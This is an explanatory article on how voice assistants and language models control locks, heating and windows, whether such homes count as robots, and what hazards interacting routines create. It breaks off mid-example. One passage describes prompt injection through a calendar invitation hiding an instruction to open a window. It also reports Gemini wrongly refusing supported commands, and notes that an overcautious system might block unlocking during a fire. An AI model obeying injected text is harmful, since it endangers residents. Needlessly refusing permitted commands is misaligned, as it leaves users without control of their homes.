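# Voice assistants and social robots that control locks, heating and lights: when a speaker becomes part of a robot

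## How a spoken request moves a lock or starts a boiler

A smart speaker has microphones and a loudspeaker through which people use a voice assistant, which is software that answers spoken or typed requests or acts on them. Amazon released the first commercial model, the Echo, in 2014 with its assistant Alexa. Google followed in 2016 with the Google Home speaker and Google Assistant, and Apple in 2018 with the HomePod and Siri. On its own, a smart speaker plays music, sets timers and answers questions. Many owners also connect theirs to lamps, heating and door locks, so a request spoken in one room can lock or unlock a door elsewhere in the home.

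Moving a lock or starting a boiler by voice takes more equipment than the speaker. A sensor measures something, such as sound, temperature or whether a door is shut. An actuator, such as a lock motor, boiler switch or window opener, changes something physical. A hub is a device or service that connects the sensors and actuators to the assistant, passing on its commands and reporting the state of the locks, heating and lights. Together with the speaker, the assistant and the cloud services behind them, which are programs on companies' own computers that the home reaches over the internet, these parts make up a home system. Such a system senses, decides and moves things, which is enough to meet a common definition of a robot. A social robot, which has a body and interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression, can replace the speaker and send the same commands to the same lock.

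In a small flat, for example, a smart speaker stands in the living room, and a presence sensor on the ceiling detects whether anyone is there. The front door has a motorised lock, a wall thermostat controls a gas boiler, a motor opens and closes the bedroom window, and the lamps contain radios. These are ordinary products from different companies, and each works without the speaker. If the window opens by mistake during a storm, safety (protection against accidental harm) has failed, whereas a stranger on the landing getting the lock to open is a failure of security (protection against deliberate attack).

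The resident, leaving for the weekend, says: "lock up and turn the heating down".

### From the wake word to the bolt

The speaker's microphones run all the time, but at first a small program inside the speaker checks the sound only for the wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Google"). When the program detects it, the speaker starts to process the request, which on most models means sending the sound to the speaker company's cloud. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes an optional setting, Continued Conversation, that keeps the speaker listening for a few seconds after each answer so that a follow-up needs no "Hey Google".

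Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. This usually happens in the speaker company's cloud, though some newer speakers do part of it on the device.

Software then has to work out from the text what the resident wants. The newest assistants use a language model, an AI system trained on text, to do this. The model needs the resident's sentence and a list of the flat's devices, their current states and the commands each accepts. "Lock up" may or may not include closing the bedroom window, and "down" doesn't specify a temperature, so the model has to infer these details or the assistant has to ask the resident. Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon rebuilt around language models, does this work on Amazon Bedrock, the company's cloud service for such models, according to Amazon's introduction to the product.

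A language model produces text, so to turn a bolt it must issue a tool call, a structured command to another program. This request would need two, one to lock the front door and one to set the thermostat to, say, 16 degrees. Amazon sorts the programs its models may call into "experts", which are groups of systems, instructions and APIs (an API is the fixed set of commands that one program accepts from another). Each expert handles one type of task. Amazon also says in a technical account of Alexa+ that the models can string several calls together, which a two-part request like this one depends on.

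The command now has to pass from the assistant's maker to the lock's maker. Amazon describes the usual route in its developer documentation. During set-up, the lock company's software tells Alexa which properties and commands the lock supports, and the resident links the lock account to the Amazon account. When the resident later asks for the door to be locked, Alexa sends that software a message called a directive, and the lock company's cloud locks the door. The cloud and the lock also communicate over the internet, according to Amazon's *Alexa Smart Home Skills*. A command spoken a few metres from the door can therefore pass through both companies' data centres before it reaches the lock.

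Commands can take a shorter route to devices that support Matter, a common standard that lets products from different companies work together. A hub in the home can control these devices directly. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*, reported that Google had improved this local control in October 2026, so compatible devices such as Philips Hue lights should respond faster and more reliably. The language model that interprets the request still runs in Google's cloud, so only the last step is local.

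Whichever route the command takes, it travels the last few metres by radio. Mains-powered devices tend to use Wi-Fi, while battery-powered locks and sensors tend to use lower-power radios such as Zigbee, Thread or Bluetooth. When a lock receives the command, its motor turns the bolt.

The heating works less directly, because the assistant's tool call only changes the target temperature stored in the thermostat. The thermostat keeps comparing this target with the room temperature measured by its own sensor. It leaves the boiler off while the flat is warmer than 16 degrees and switches it on when the flat has cooled below that, perhaps in the middle of the night, hours after the resident has gone.

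Finally, the lock measures the position of its bolt and reports it back, and the speaker announces that the door is locked. A lock that senses only its bolt will report "locked" even if the door is ajar. The link between the companies can also break while every device is working. In its release notes for Google Home, Google (2026) attributes many "offline" messages to hidden connection errors. In April it added a prompt to the app that appears when the link to a device maker's account has expired.

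### Fixed commands and loose requests

Most of this chain is older than language models. What has changed is the step in the middle, where text becomes a command.

Earlier assistants matched what a person said to a stored list of commands. "Lock the front door" fitted a pattern with a slot for the device's name, and "set the thermostat to 16 degrees" fitted another with a slot for the number. Amazon still provides the voice patterns for locks, so lock companies don't have to write their own for Alexa. Residents, however, had to learn the patterns. When Amazon (2023) announced a new large language model for Alexa, it acknowledged that "you still have to remember specific phrases and device names". Google's *Gemini for Home*, the post that introduced the replacement for Google Assistant, also describes the old way of speaking to a home as "rigid, specific commands". An earlier assistant might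 well have failed on "Lock up and turn the heating down", because the request names no lock or temperature and asks for two things at once.

A language model accepts much looser speech. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* gives the example "It's dark in this room", after which Alexa adjusts the lights in the appropriate room. Amazon chose that example to sell the product, but a Consumer Reports reviewer describes the same ability from use. "Turn on the light over the sink" worked although the lamp had a different name, and the remark that the bathroom was really damp switched on the exhaust fan. The second request left more to the software, because the reviewer mentioned only a condition and the software picked the actuator and the action.

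In the example flat, a complaint that the bedroom is stuffy could open the window in the same way. The window motor would get the same command whether the resident had asked for the window to be opened or the system had wrongly guessed that they wanted it open.

Letting people phrase requests more loosely also made assistants' responses somewhat less predictable. In May 2026 Google promised "a more consistent and predictable response" to phrases such as "set brightness to 0", used to turn lights off, or a request to make the living room "a little warmer". Assistants with a fixed list of commands seldom had that problem, because a phrase was either on the list or not.

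Models now also write routines, which are stored rules that run an action when a condition is met. People used to build these in an app's menus, but with Gemini for Home a resident can describe one in a sentence, for example asking for the porch lights to come on and the front door to lock every day at sunset. In May 2026 Google extended the conditions to anything a compatible camera can recognise, so "car door left open" or "person takes out the trash" can trigger any other device in the home. A routine runs later, without anyone speaking, and any misunderstanding in it repeats each time the condition is met.

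An assistant's language model receives text from calendars, lists and web pages as well as its owner's requests. Prompt injection is text, sound or images from an outsider that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. For example, an outsider could attempt it by sending a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to open the bedroom window.

### What the current assistants control

Gemini for Home, which Google began rolling out in autumn 2025, covers nearly everything in the example flat. In Google's launch post, a user switches off the lights with some exceptions, locks the front door and asks whether the doors are locked. By May 2026, a single spoken command could lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast. Google moved the assistant to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, that same month. According to Google's announcement of the redesigned Google Home app, the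 app manages passcodes for the Nest x Yale lock and controls Nest thermostats' schedules and "hot water boost".

The separate Gemini phone app can also control home devices. Google lists lights and switches, thermostats and heaters, curtains, blinds and shutters, and appliances such as washers and vacuums, but not locks. For sensitive devices like locks, the phone sends the user to the Google Home app instead, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta*.

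Basic control of devices is free, but creating automations by describing them requires a subscription that started at $10 a month. The new assistant is still in early access in twenty countries. A household that switches cannot go back, and the switch applies to everyone who lives there. Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, quotes Google's announcement that it will retire Google Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027. This will end the older method of fixed commands in homes that run on Google's speakers.

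Alexa+ controls a similar range of devices. Amazon's help page gives an example in which one spoken sentence turns on the lights in two rooms and opens the blinds. Amazon lists Philips Hue lamps and Roborock vacuum cleaners among the compatible products. Its lock interface lets device makers offer both locking and unlocking by voice. Siri works through Apple's Home app, which controls lights, locks, thermostats and window coverings from other manufacturers.

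Home Assistant is open-source software that runs on a computer in the owner's home, connects devices of almost any brand, and lets the owner choose which language model, if any, to attach. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) attached Anthropic's model Claude using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call other programs. A small program on his own network translated the model's requests into structured commands for the home server, and an access token, a long password issued by the server, authorized the connection. Claude could then switch devices on and off, adjust the climate, control media players and set timers. When asked about the bedroom, it reported ceiling lights at roughly 52% brightness, air conditioning at 24.2 degrees and humidity of 44%.

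Bhutani chose this arrangement for privacy, and it kept his home server off the public internet. But the model runs on Anthropic's computers, so whatever it reads about the bedroom is sent there. A fully local version would need a language model running in the home too.

Google has similarly begun to open its system to outside software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, reports that early-access MCP tools now let "personal agents" (AI programs that act on a user's behalf) create and update automations in a Google home. The speaker, the lock and the model that wrote an automation may then come from three different companies.

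The motorised window is the most awkward device in the flat to classify. Google's list for the phone app includes window coverings, and the examples for Alexa+ include blinds. Home Assistant puts window motors under "covers", along with blinds and shutters. The commands for all of these are much the same, open and close, but only opening the window can let in rain or a burglar.

### Reliability in late 2026

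Google's update notes are the fullest public record of how these assistants go wrong, because each listed repair identifies a fault. They show what kinds of error occurred in real homes, but not how often.

Some faults arose at the first step, when the assistant has to hear the command. An update at the end of September made Gemini better at picking out commands in noisy rooms, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*. A month later, Google dealt with another problem, in which Gemini had been telling users it misunderstood commands they had never issued, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs*.

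Interpreting requests caused more trouble. In May Google had already reduced the cases in which Gemini wrongly responded that it could not do something it supports, such as controlling lights. These refusals were still on the list on November 12, when Keverenge reported that Gemini handled complex commands more reliably. If a request matches several devices, as "turn the heating down" does in a home with two thermostats, Gemini can now ask which one the person meant instead of guessing.

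Two weeks later, an update included a fix for lost context between requests. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, gives the example of someone who has the living room lights turned off and soon afterwards asks for them back on, a request that had sometimes failed. The update also completed a speed improvement for common light and thermostat commands. Delay had been a long-running complaint, and earlier work in April had cut up to 1.5 seconds from the time taken to control a light or a plug.

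These repairs seem to have helped in at least one household. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, written on December 3, Grush (2026) found that the new assistant had problems at first but was much better after the late-November updates, even on old speakers. Most of his devices carried over. One cheap smart plug stopped working, and a JBL smart display stayed on a reduced version of Google Assistant, which still controlled the home but failed more often on searches and other general requests. He advises owners of Sonos speakers to wait, because the switch can break Sonos's own voice commands.

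Reports on Alexa+ are more divided. The reviewer at Consumer Reports was pleased with it, but Martin Thalberg, a German user with several Echo devices, switched it off after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he argues that Amazon made Alexa cleverer but spoiled what had worked well, which for him was mostly switching lights, setting timers and keeping a shopping list. The two opinions are compatible, because the reviewer valued being able to speak loosely, while Thalberg had long since learned the fixed phrases and wanted them to keep working.

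Interpreting a request well doesn't help when the assistant can't reach the cloud. On July 23, 2026, an Alexa outage affected home security systems. Younker (2026), in *Amazon Alexa was down*, reported that Alexa was failing to connect with Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells, cameras and alarms.

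## When a connected speaker counts as a robot

When the internet connection fails, the example flat becomes a set of separate appliances again. The thermostat still holds its temperature and the resident can still turn the lock by hand, but can no longer control both with one spoken command. When the connection works, some writers on security and law would call the whole arrangement a robot. Others wouldn't, either because it has no body or because it mostly does what people tell it.

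Whether a connected speaker counts as part of a robot affects what people check. Someone who sees a speaker, a lock and a window motor as one machine, rather than three products, will check what can go wrong when they work together as well as checking each one.

### Sensing, thinking and acting

The most common definition of a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses, and acts on the world as a result. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2015) explains this definition with two devices that don't meet it. A laptop with a camera senses and processes, but it doesn't act on the world. A remote-control car with a camera senses and moves, but the person holding the controls does the processing.

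Each ability comes in degrees. Sphero, a programmable toy ball, senses little beyond its own orientation, its distance from the player and whether someone is shaking it, while the research robot PR2 carries dozens of sensors. Driverless cars do nearly all their own processing, but a pilot does most of it for a Predator drone.

The word "act" is hard to define. Calo's working rule is that a system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and that giving people information in a form they can understand doesn't count. Under this rule, a speaker that announces an open bedroom window doesn't act, but a system that closes the window does. Calo adopts the rule because a looser meaning would make it unclear how robots differ from smartphones. In a loose sense, a phone also acts on the room it is in, since its loudspeaker moves air and its screen gives off light.

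Calo then tests the rule on an imaginary room similar to the flat. A projected human figure appears to walk around in it, and a program with sensors, loudspeakers and plenty of processing power interacts with visitors. The program also has a line of credit and can order takeaway food. The room has no arms or wheels, yet Calo thinks it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that the system acts on the world. The case for the flat is stronger, because its own motors move a bolt and a window, whereas the room depends on a restaurant and a courier.

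### The engineers' wording

Engineers have a stricter definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the vocabulary for its robotics standards in ISO 8373. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning", and autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), leaves both definitions unchanged.

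This wording excludes many devices that the "sense, think and act" definition includes. A robot has to be a mechanism that travels, handles things or positions them. In the flat, an actuator is anything that changes something physical, including the switch that starts the boiler. ISO uses the word more narrowly, for a part that turns energy into motion of the robot. A lamp has no such part, and a boiler switch hardly has one.

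The lock and the window are harder to dismiss, since each has a motor that moves something to a set position. The committee probably didn't have a sliding bolt in mind when it wrote "positioning", but the word doesn't exclude one. The notes in the draft complicate the case because they classify robots by basic structure as manipulators, mobile platforms, wearable robots or combinations of these. The flat is neither mobile nor worn, so it would have to be a manipulator, an arrangement of segments "jointed or sliding relative to one another". A window hinged to its frame arguably fits that phrase, but other engineers would find it odd to call it a manipulator.

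Under the ISO standard, a robot includes its control system, which can be both hardware and software, and the controller doesn't have to share a housing with the moving parts. ISO's definition of an industrial robot system covers the arm together with any vision equipment or weld controller the task needs. Cloud software that commands a window motor could therefore belong to the same robot as the motor. The standard also sets no minimum level of autonomy and requires only "a degree" of it.

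### Bodies and networks

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people, in places such as homes, schools and hospitals. It needs a physical body with sensors and motors that it uses. An animated character on a screen doesn't qualify, however well it converses, but a screen can serve as the robot's face if the body underneath it moves. A smart speaker doesn't qualify because it can't move. Connecting it to a lock doesn't obviously make it a robot, since the lock is not part of the body that people talk to.

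Blueskeye, a company that works on emotionally aware assistants, argues in *Are voice assistants social robots?* that they are not. It reserves the word "robot" for something physical that can act on its physical environment, and suggests calling software that acts only on data an "agent". The article still finds more similarities than differences between assistants and talking robots. Both have to work out who in a group is speaking and to whom, and both can use the same software to manage a conversation, though a robot can also turn its head to look for people it has missed. For Blueskeye, the important difference is that a human-sized robot can injure people and a virtual assistant can't.

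That is fair for an assistant on a screen in a hotel lobby, the sort of product the article discusses. But the assistant in the flat can unlock the front door at night, so by the article's own test it is physical enough and acts on its surroundings, unless we say that only the lock acts and the assistant just sends it a message. Much of the disagreement about connected speakers is about whether the speaker, the software and the lock count as one thing.

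The term "embodied agent" raises the same difficulty. An agent here is software that chooses actions to carry out a task, and an embodied agent has a physical body through which it senses and acts. Calo describes the fullest kind of robot as a "corporeal object with the capacity to exert itself physically". Jack Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, thinks that talk of embodiment can mislead. He points out that computers have always had bodies, and that a laptop dropped on a foot can break a toe. He puts the emphasis on a robot's programming and its interaction with its surroundings, which together cause the physical effect. If Balkin is right, the assistant in the flat is embodied in the relevant sense because code makes the window move, and the shape of the hardware is secondary.

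In the 2000s, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, worked on a robot spread over a network. Their "ubiquitous robot" combined a software robot, a mobile robot and sensors embedded in the surroundings. The software robot could serve as the mobile robot's brain and could also interact with people. The flat already has a software robot in the assistant and a sensor on the ceiling that detects presence. A robot vacuum would add the missing mobile robot.

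### Embodiment, emergence and social valence

Calo treats "sense, think and act" as a technical definition only, like describing the internet by its cables and protocols. For law, he looks at three features that set robots apart from earlier technology. Embodiment means that software can act physically, and so can injure people or damage property. Emergence means useful behaviour that nobody could fully predict. He avoids calling this "autonomy" because the word suggests that the machine intends something. Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots more as they would to a living thing than to an object.

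The flat has embodiment as soon as someone connects the lock, and the loudspeaker's voice supplies at least some social valence. Emergence is the one feature on Calo's list that connected homes largely lacked before language models. An assistant that matched requests to a stored list of phrases left little room for surprise. But when a reviewer mentioned a damp bathroom to an assistant that used a language model, the software selected both the device and the action, and switched on an exhaust fan.

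Cofone (2018) uses the same features to place AI agents on a continuum from tools to persons, and divides emergence into agency and unpredictability. A home system can have one without the other. If one routine opens the window at 20 degrees and another turns up the heating when the room cools, the result may surprise everyone, even though neither routine involves a choice. An assistant that chooses the fan for a damp bathroom shows agency, but its choice is easy to predict.

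Balkin objects to calling any feature of a technology essential. Decades ago, he writes, people might have said that the essential thing about a cell phone was making calls away from home, but few would say so now. In smart homes, another of his examples, self-learning software can change the temperature or unlock a gate, and a home that also orders groceries and briefs its owner on the day mixes physical, economic and social effects. He doubts that a sharp line between robots and other AI systems will help lawyers, and argues that a good definition depends on its purpose. For someone who wants to know how a home system can hurt people or let a burglar in, the useful definition picks out systems in which a software error can make something move. The social-robot definition misses many of these systems because it was written for a different purpose.

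### Schneier's distributed robot

The best-known argument that connected devices add up to a robot comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier. He made it in a magazine essay, Schneier (2016), in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, and more fully a year later in his newsletter, Schneier (2017), in *Crypto-Gram*. It runs as follows:

1. The Internet of Things, his name for the mass of everyday objects that now contain networked computers, has sensors that collect data about people and their surroundings. Thermostats have them, and so do streets and phones.
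2. Processors in the devices, and increasingly in the cloud, work out what the data mean and what to do about it.
3. Actuators then change the physical world. A smart thermostat measures the temperature so that it can control the furnace.
4. Something that senses, thinks and acts is a robot, by what Schneier calls "the classic definition".
5. The Internet of Things is therefore a robot, a "world-size" one that nobody deliberately designed.

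Steps 1 to 3 are facts about the devices, and the flat contains an example of each. Step 4 is the definition Calo also starts from. But the conclusion needs a further premise, that the sensors, processors and actuators belong to a single thing. A hardware shop that stocks thermometers, calculators and electric drills is not a robot. The parts have to be connected so that what one measures changes what another does.

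Schneier says the parts of his world-size robot are connected, though loosely. It has no single body, central brain or goal, and different people control different parts of it in different ways. In the earlier essay he allowed that it might be more like an organism. He uses the comparison to draw attention to the connections. He writes that a weakness may lie in the interaction between two systems that are each secure on their own, so that neither is at fault. He also calls for a new government regulator.

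### Whether the flat is one machine

The objections that Schneier concedes have less force against a flat than against the whole internet. One is the lack of a single body. The lock and the window are fixed to walls several metres apart, which would rule the flat out if a robot had to come in one shell, but a factory arm is still a robot when its controller stands in a cabinet next to it. The arm and its controller cannot do their jobs without each other, whereas each device in the flat works alone. Even so, the devices in the flat are far more closely joined than a thermostat in one country and a street sensor in another. The assistant has a list of the flat's devices and can read the state of the window before it locks the door, while no system has such a list for the whole world.

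The lack of a single goal is a weak objection, since none of the definitions requires one. A humanoid that loads the dishwasher in the morning and waters the plants in the evening has no single goal either. However, a designer who builds one robot for two tasks has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. In the flat, the thermostat may hold the room at 20 degrees while a routine keeps the window open for fresh air, without any designer having had to decide between them.

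The lack of a single controller is the most serious of the three. But robots work in layers too, so the fact that the thermostat runs the boiler by itself is not enough to rule the system out. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators, describes language models steering a four-legged robot through a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns high-level commands into coordinated leg movements. The model sent speeds and turns, which the policy carried out by moving the joints. An assistant that sets a target of 16 degrees and leaves the boiler to the thermostat does much the same.

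The main difference is that the assistant can control every part of the flat but shares that control with other sources of commands. In those tests, only the language model gave commands. The lock in the flat takes commands from the assistant, its maker's app and routines, and more than one person may be using each. An engineer would therefore consider the flat a poor robot, and if the door opens at three in the morning, there are several possible sources to check.

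### Remote controls and degrees of autonomy

A simpler reason to deny that the speaker is part of a robot is that it only transmits the resident's order. A resident who says "lock the front door" has already noticed that the door is open and decided what to do about it, like the person steering the remote-control car. The ISO standard supports this objection by listing a remote manipulator under human control as a "robotic device", its term for a mechanism that uses robotic technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot.

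The objection succeeds for that request, but not for everything the same equipment does. Calo points out that machines under remote control often do part of the processing. The Mars Rover won't necessarily follow a suggestion from NASA that would take it over a cliff, and pilots can fly some military drones by clicking on a map and letting the aircraft find its own way. How far the flat resembles a remote control depends on what the resident leaves to it, and it is useful to distinguish four degrees of autonomy.

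At the lowest degree of autonomy, the system relays a command. The resident names the action and the device, such as a lock, and the software translates the words into a message for that device. The software may mishear the resident, but it doesn't choose the action.

When the system runs a routine, it carries out a decision that a person made in advance, and that person need not be present. For example, a door can lock at sunset whether or not anyone is home. A thermostat that starts the boiler at night is also running a routine, since it follows a target that somebody set. Because the rule is fixed, the resident can read it beforehand and see what the system will do.

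When a resident makes a vague request, they supply an aim and the software plans which devices to use, at what settings and in what order. "Lock up and turn the heating down" requires a little of this planning, and a complaint that the bedroom is stuffy requires more. The person who spoke is usually still in the room and can object.

A system that acts without being asked chooses both the moment and the action. For example, an assistant might close the window because the presence sensor has detected nobody since morning and rain is forecast, even though nobody requested this or wrote a rule for it. Google's camera-triggered routines come close, but a person still describes the condition. An outside agent that writes automations by itself comes closer, because software has made the rule that later runs without anyone present.

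According to a note in the standard, people can evaluate a system's degree of autonomy by the quality of its decision-making and its independence from humans, so these cases don't quite form a single scale. A routine is highly independent but decides almost nothing. A vague request leaves a good deal for the software to decide, but the system is less independent because a person is standing next to the speaker. Only a system that acts unasked is high on both. A routine is probably enough to meet ISO's requirement of some autonomy, whereas Calo's emergence hardly appears until the software starts to plan.

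The model of a speaker therefore can't settle whether it counts as a robot, because the same speaker may serve as a remote control and, five minutes later, as part of something much more like a robot.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies each definition to seven cases, on the assumption that the assistant uses a language model and that a system "acts" only if it changes its surroundings directly.

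| Case | Sense, think, act | ISO 8373 | Social robot | Ubiquitous robot | Embodiment, emergence, social valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare speaker | No: it only informs | No: nothing travels, handles or positions | No: it talks but has no motors | No: software only | Social valence, some emergence |
| A thermostat alone | Yes, barely: it measures, compares and switches the boiler | No: autonomous, but not a moving mechanism | No | No | Weak embodiment |
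| A speaker with a lamp | Borderline: it changes the light, usually on a person's order | No | No | No: nothing mobile | Social valence, some emergence, weak embodiment |
| The example home | Yes, when it does more than relay commands | Doubtful: two motors position things, but the flat is hardly one mechanism | No: the part that talks doesn't move | In part: nothing mobile | All three |
| A speaker that directs a robot vacuum | Yes, though the vacuum qualifies without the speaker | Yes for the vacuum; the speaker is a user interface | No, unless the vacuum's makers built it to interact with people | Yes, if the home also has sensors | All three |
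| A talking robot without hands | Yes, weakly, if it moves | Yes, if it drives or turns by itself | Yes, if its body has and uses motors | No, on its own | Strong social valence, some emergence, weak embodiment |
| A humanoid | Yes | Yes, unless a person operates it remotely | Yes, if its makers built it to interact with people | Only with network software and sensors around it | All three, if its software can plan |

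A thermostat meets all the conditions of the "sense, think and act" definition, yet hardly anyone would call it a robot. One can accept that it counts and put it at the very bottom of a continuum, as Calo's account allows, or one can require more than the three abilities. Either way, saying that a home system "senses, thinks and acts" establishes less about whether it is a robot than it seems to, because a thermostat does the same.

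The lamp is hard to classify because it is unclear what counts as a direct change. A lamp surely alters a dark room by lighting it, but so does a phone's screen. The distinction matters little for safety unless someone depends on the light, for instance on a staircase.

A speaker can operate a robot vacuum without being part of the robot. ISO counts spoken exchanges as a form of human–robot interaction, so a speaker that relays a user's spoken command to start is a user interface, like a button on the vacuum's lid. The vacuum still navigates around the furniture by itself. If the assistant also determines when the vacuum runs, by checking a presence sensor to see whether the flat is empty, it takes over some of the control, and the distinction between interface and controller becomes less clear.

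The talking robot without hands has a face and a turning head, so people would readily call it a robot, but by itself it can do almost nothing to a home. The bare speaker looks like a household appliance, yet it can open the front door through the hub it is connected to. A buyer who judges the danger by appearance will therefore misjudge both devices. If the talking robot is connected to the same hub, it can control the same devices as the speaker, and can open the door by operating the lock instead of using its own body.

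Even the humanoid is a "robotic device" under the standard, rather than a robot, if a person in another building sees through its camera and moves its arms. The reason is the same as for the remote manipulator.

The example home is a robot under the most commonly quoted definition, a doubtful case under the engineers' definition, and not a robot under the social-robot definition. The functional definition seems the right one to use for accidents and attacks, since a wrongly opened window lets in rain whether or not its motor belongs to a "mechanism". Using that definition does not mean that rules for robots automatically apply to the home.

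### The same software in a flat and in a humanoid

A few years ago, the controlling software was another way to tell a speaker from a robot, because chat software answered questions while specialised programs moved robots. Language models have made that distinction hard to keep.

Berman and colleagues reported in July 2026 on tests in which general-purpose language models controlled several simulated robots and a real four-legged one, the Unitree Go2. The results depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. When the models had to drive the joints themselves, they mostly failed, and none got a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. The best model completed 5.5% of its tasks when it directly controlled a simulated arm. Models did much better when they supervised a pretrained policy, and could then walk a robot through simple surroundings. The researchers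 concluded that the models of the time couldn't control a humanoid without such a policy.

By November, language models could control a simulated humanoid robot well enough to complete some tasks. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. On each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. It kept only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack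 in 90 attempts.

These tests were simulations, and the two sets used different tasks, so the difference in scores doesn't measure four months of progress. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports a similar result. Language models came first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. It also found that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

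A general language model can therefore interpret a complaint about a stuffy bedroom and also make a humanoid robot walk across a room. Bhutani connected Claude to his home server to adjust the climate, and Berman and colleagues tested models from the same family on robots. So knowing that a language model controls a device is no longer enough to tell whether the device is a speaker connected to a lock or a robot with legs.

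The flat is easier to control than a legged robot. Berman and colleagues estimated that driving a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models they tested produced one every few seconds, so they paused the simulator between commands. A lock needs only one command, which its own electronics carry out.

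## Accidents: wrong actions, interacting devices and outages

A single mistaken command can leave a home unlocked all night, with no attacker involved. *IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) traces dangerous states in connected homes to buggy apps, unforeseen interactions between apps, and failures of devices or connections. Language models have since added another source of error, because an assistant can choose the wrong action for a vague request. It can also mistake a voice on the television for a command.

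### Hazards and reversibility

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, as an unlocked front door at night can lead to a burglary. On most nights no one breaks in, so a faulty routine can keep unlocking the door for months before the household notices. A hazard's seriousness depends on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. In a home, harm becomes more likely the longer the hazard goes unnoticed.

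Reversibility is how far people can put things back as they were. The device is usually easy to reset, since one command closes a window or locks a door, but the consequences may be permanent. For example, locking a door in the morning does not recover a laptop that a burglar took during the night.

The table compares wrong actions on four devices in the example flat.

| Wrong action | Possible harm | How soon someone notices | What people can undo |
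|---|---|---|---|
| Light goes off | Slight, unless someone is on a staircase or carrying something hot | At once, if anyone is in the room | The darkness, but not a fall |
| Boiler runs too long | Wasted gas, or a room too hot for a baby | Often after an hour or more, because rooms warm slowly | The temperature, over some hours |
| Boiler stays off in a frost | A dangerously cold home, or burst pipes | Within hours if someone is home, otherwise on their return | The cold, but water damage needs repairs |
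| Window opens | Rain damage or a burglary | Within minutes in an occupied room in winter, otherwise on someone's return | The open window, but not a theft |
| Door unlocks | A burglary or an assault | Perhaps never, because the door looks the same | The unlocked door, but not what an intruder did |
| Door locks | A resident shut out, or a delayed escape from a fire | When someone tries the door | The locked door, but not the lost minutes |

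An assistant can guess fairly safely about lamps, because people see a mistake at once and can correct it with a word. Wrongly unlocking a door is much worse, because the mistake is hard to see and could cause serious harm. Yet the two commands are almost identical in software, since each takes one short tool call. Mistakes can also last longer when nobody is home. A window left open in January can stay open all weekend in an empty flat, whereas someone sitting beside it would soon close it.

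Unlike the other devices, a door lock has conflicting requirements when it loses power or its electronics break. It should fail open so that residents can escape a fire, but fail locked to keep burglars out. Most motorised bolts in homes stay in position when the battery dies. Many have an inside knob that turns the bolt by hand, so people can leave through a locked door. This is enough for an adult who can reach the knob, but not for a small child or for a neighbour trying to get in and help.

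Routines can bring this conflict back even when the lock works perfectly. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one app that turns on the lights when a detector senses smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Each makes sense separately, since light helps people find their way out of a fire and a household may want the door locked in the evening, but together they lock the door during a fire. The researchers also point out that an overcautious system that blocks unlocking while the resident is out might block it when the home is burning.

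### How devices affect each other through the room

In the fire example, both apps use the same lamp, so anyone who reads the two rules can see the connection. But devices can also affect each other just by being in the same room. If a heater warms the air, a routine that depends on a temperature sensor may open a window, even though neither rule mentions the other device. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) identified seven physical channels through which apps could affect each other: temperature, humidity, light, motion, location, smoke and leaking water.

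Devices can trigger one another through motion, which is easy to overlook. Ozmen and colleagues describe a home in which a robot vacuum starts whenever the resident leaves. A motion sensor detects the vacuum and triggers two apps that the resident installed for coming home. With nobody home, one app turns on the lights and unlocks the patio door, and the other turns on the heater. The extra heat may then trigger a routine that opens the windows.

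Whether two devices affect each other depends on where they are and how long they run. Ding, Hu and Cheng note in *IOTSAFE* (2021) that a heater is unlikely to affect a temperature sensor in another room. A lamp changes a light sensor's reading immediately, but a heater has to run for some time before a temperature sensor shows much difference. One device can also change more than one condition, as when a heater warms a room and dries its air. Two heat sources together may bring a room to a temperature threshold much sooner than either would alone.

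### A worked example: the window opens at 26 degrees

Suppose that on a cold day the resident asks the assistant to make the flat really warm for a visitor that evening, then goes out at 10:00. The flat is at 20°C. The assistant immediately sets the thermostat to 27°C, and the boiler raises the temperature by 2°C an hour. The resident has forgotten about a routine they set up the previous summer, which opens the bedroom window when the flat reaches 26°C.

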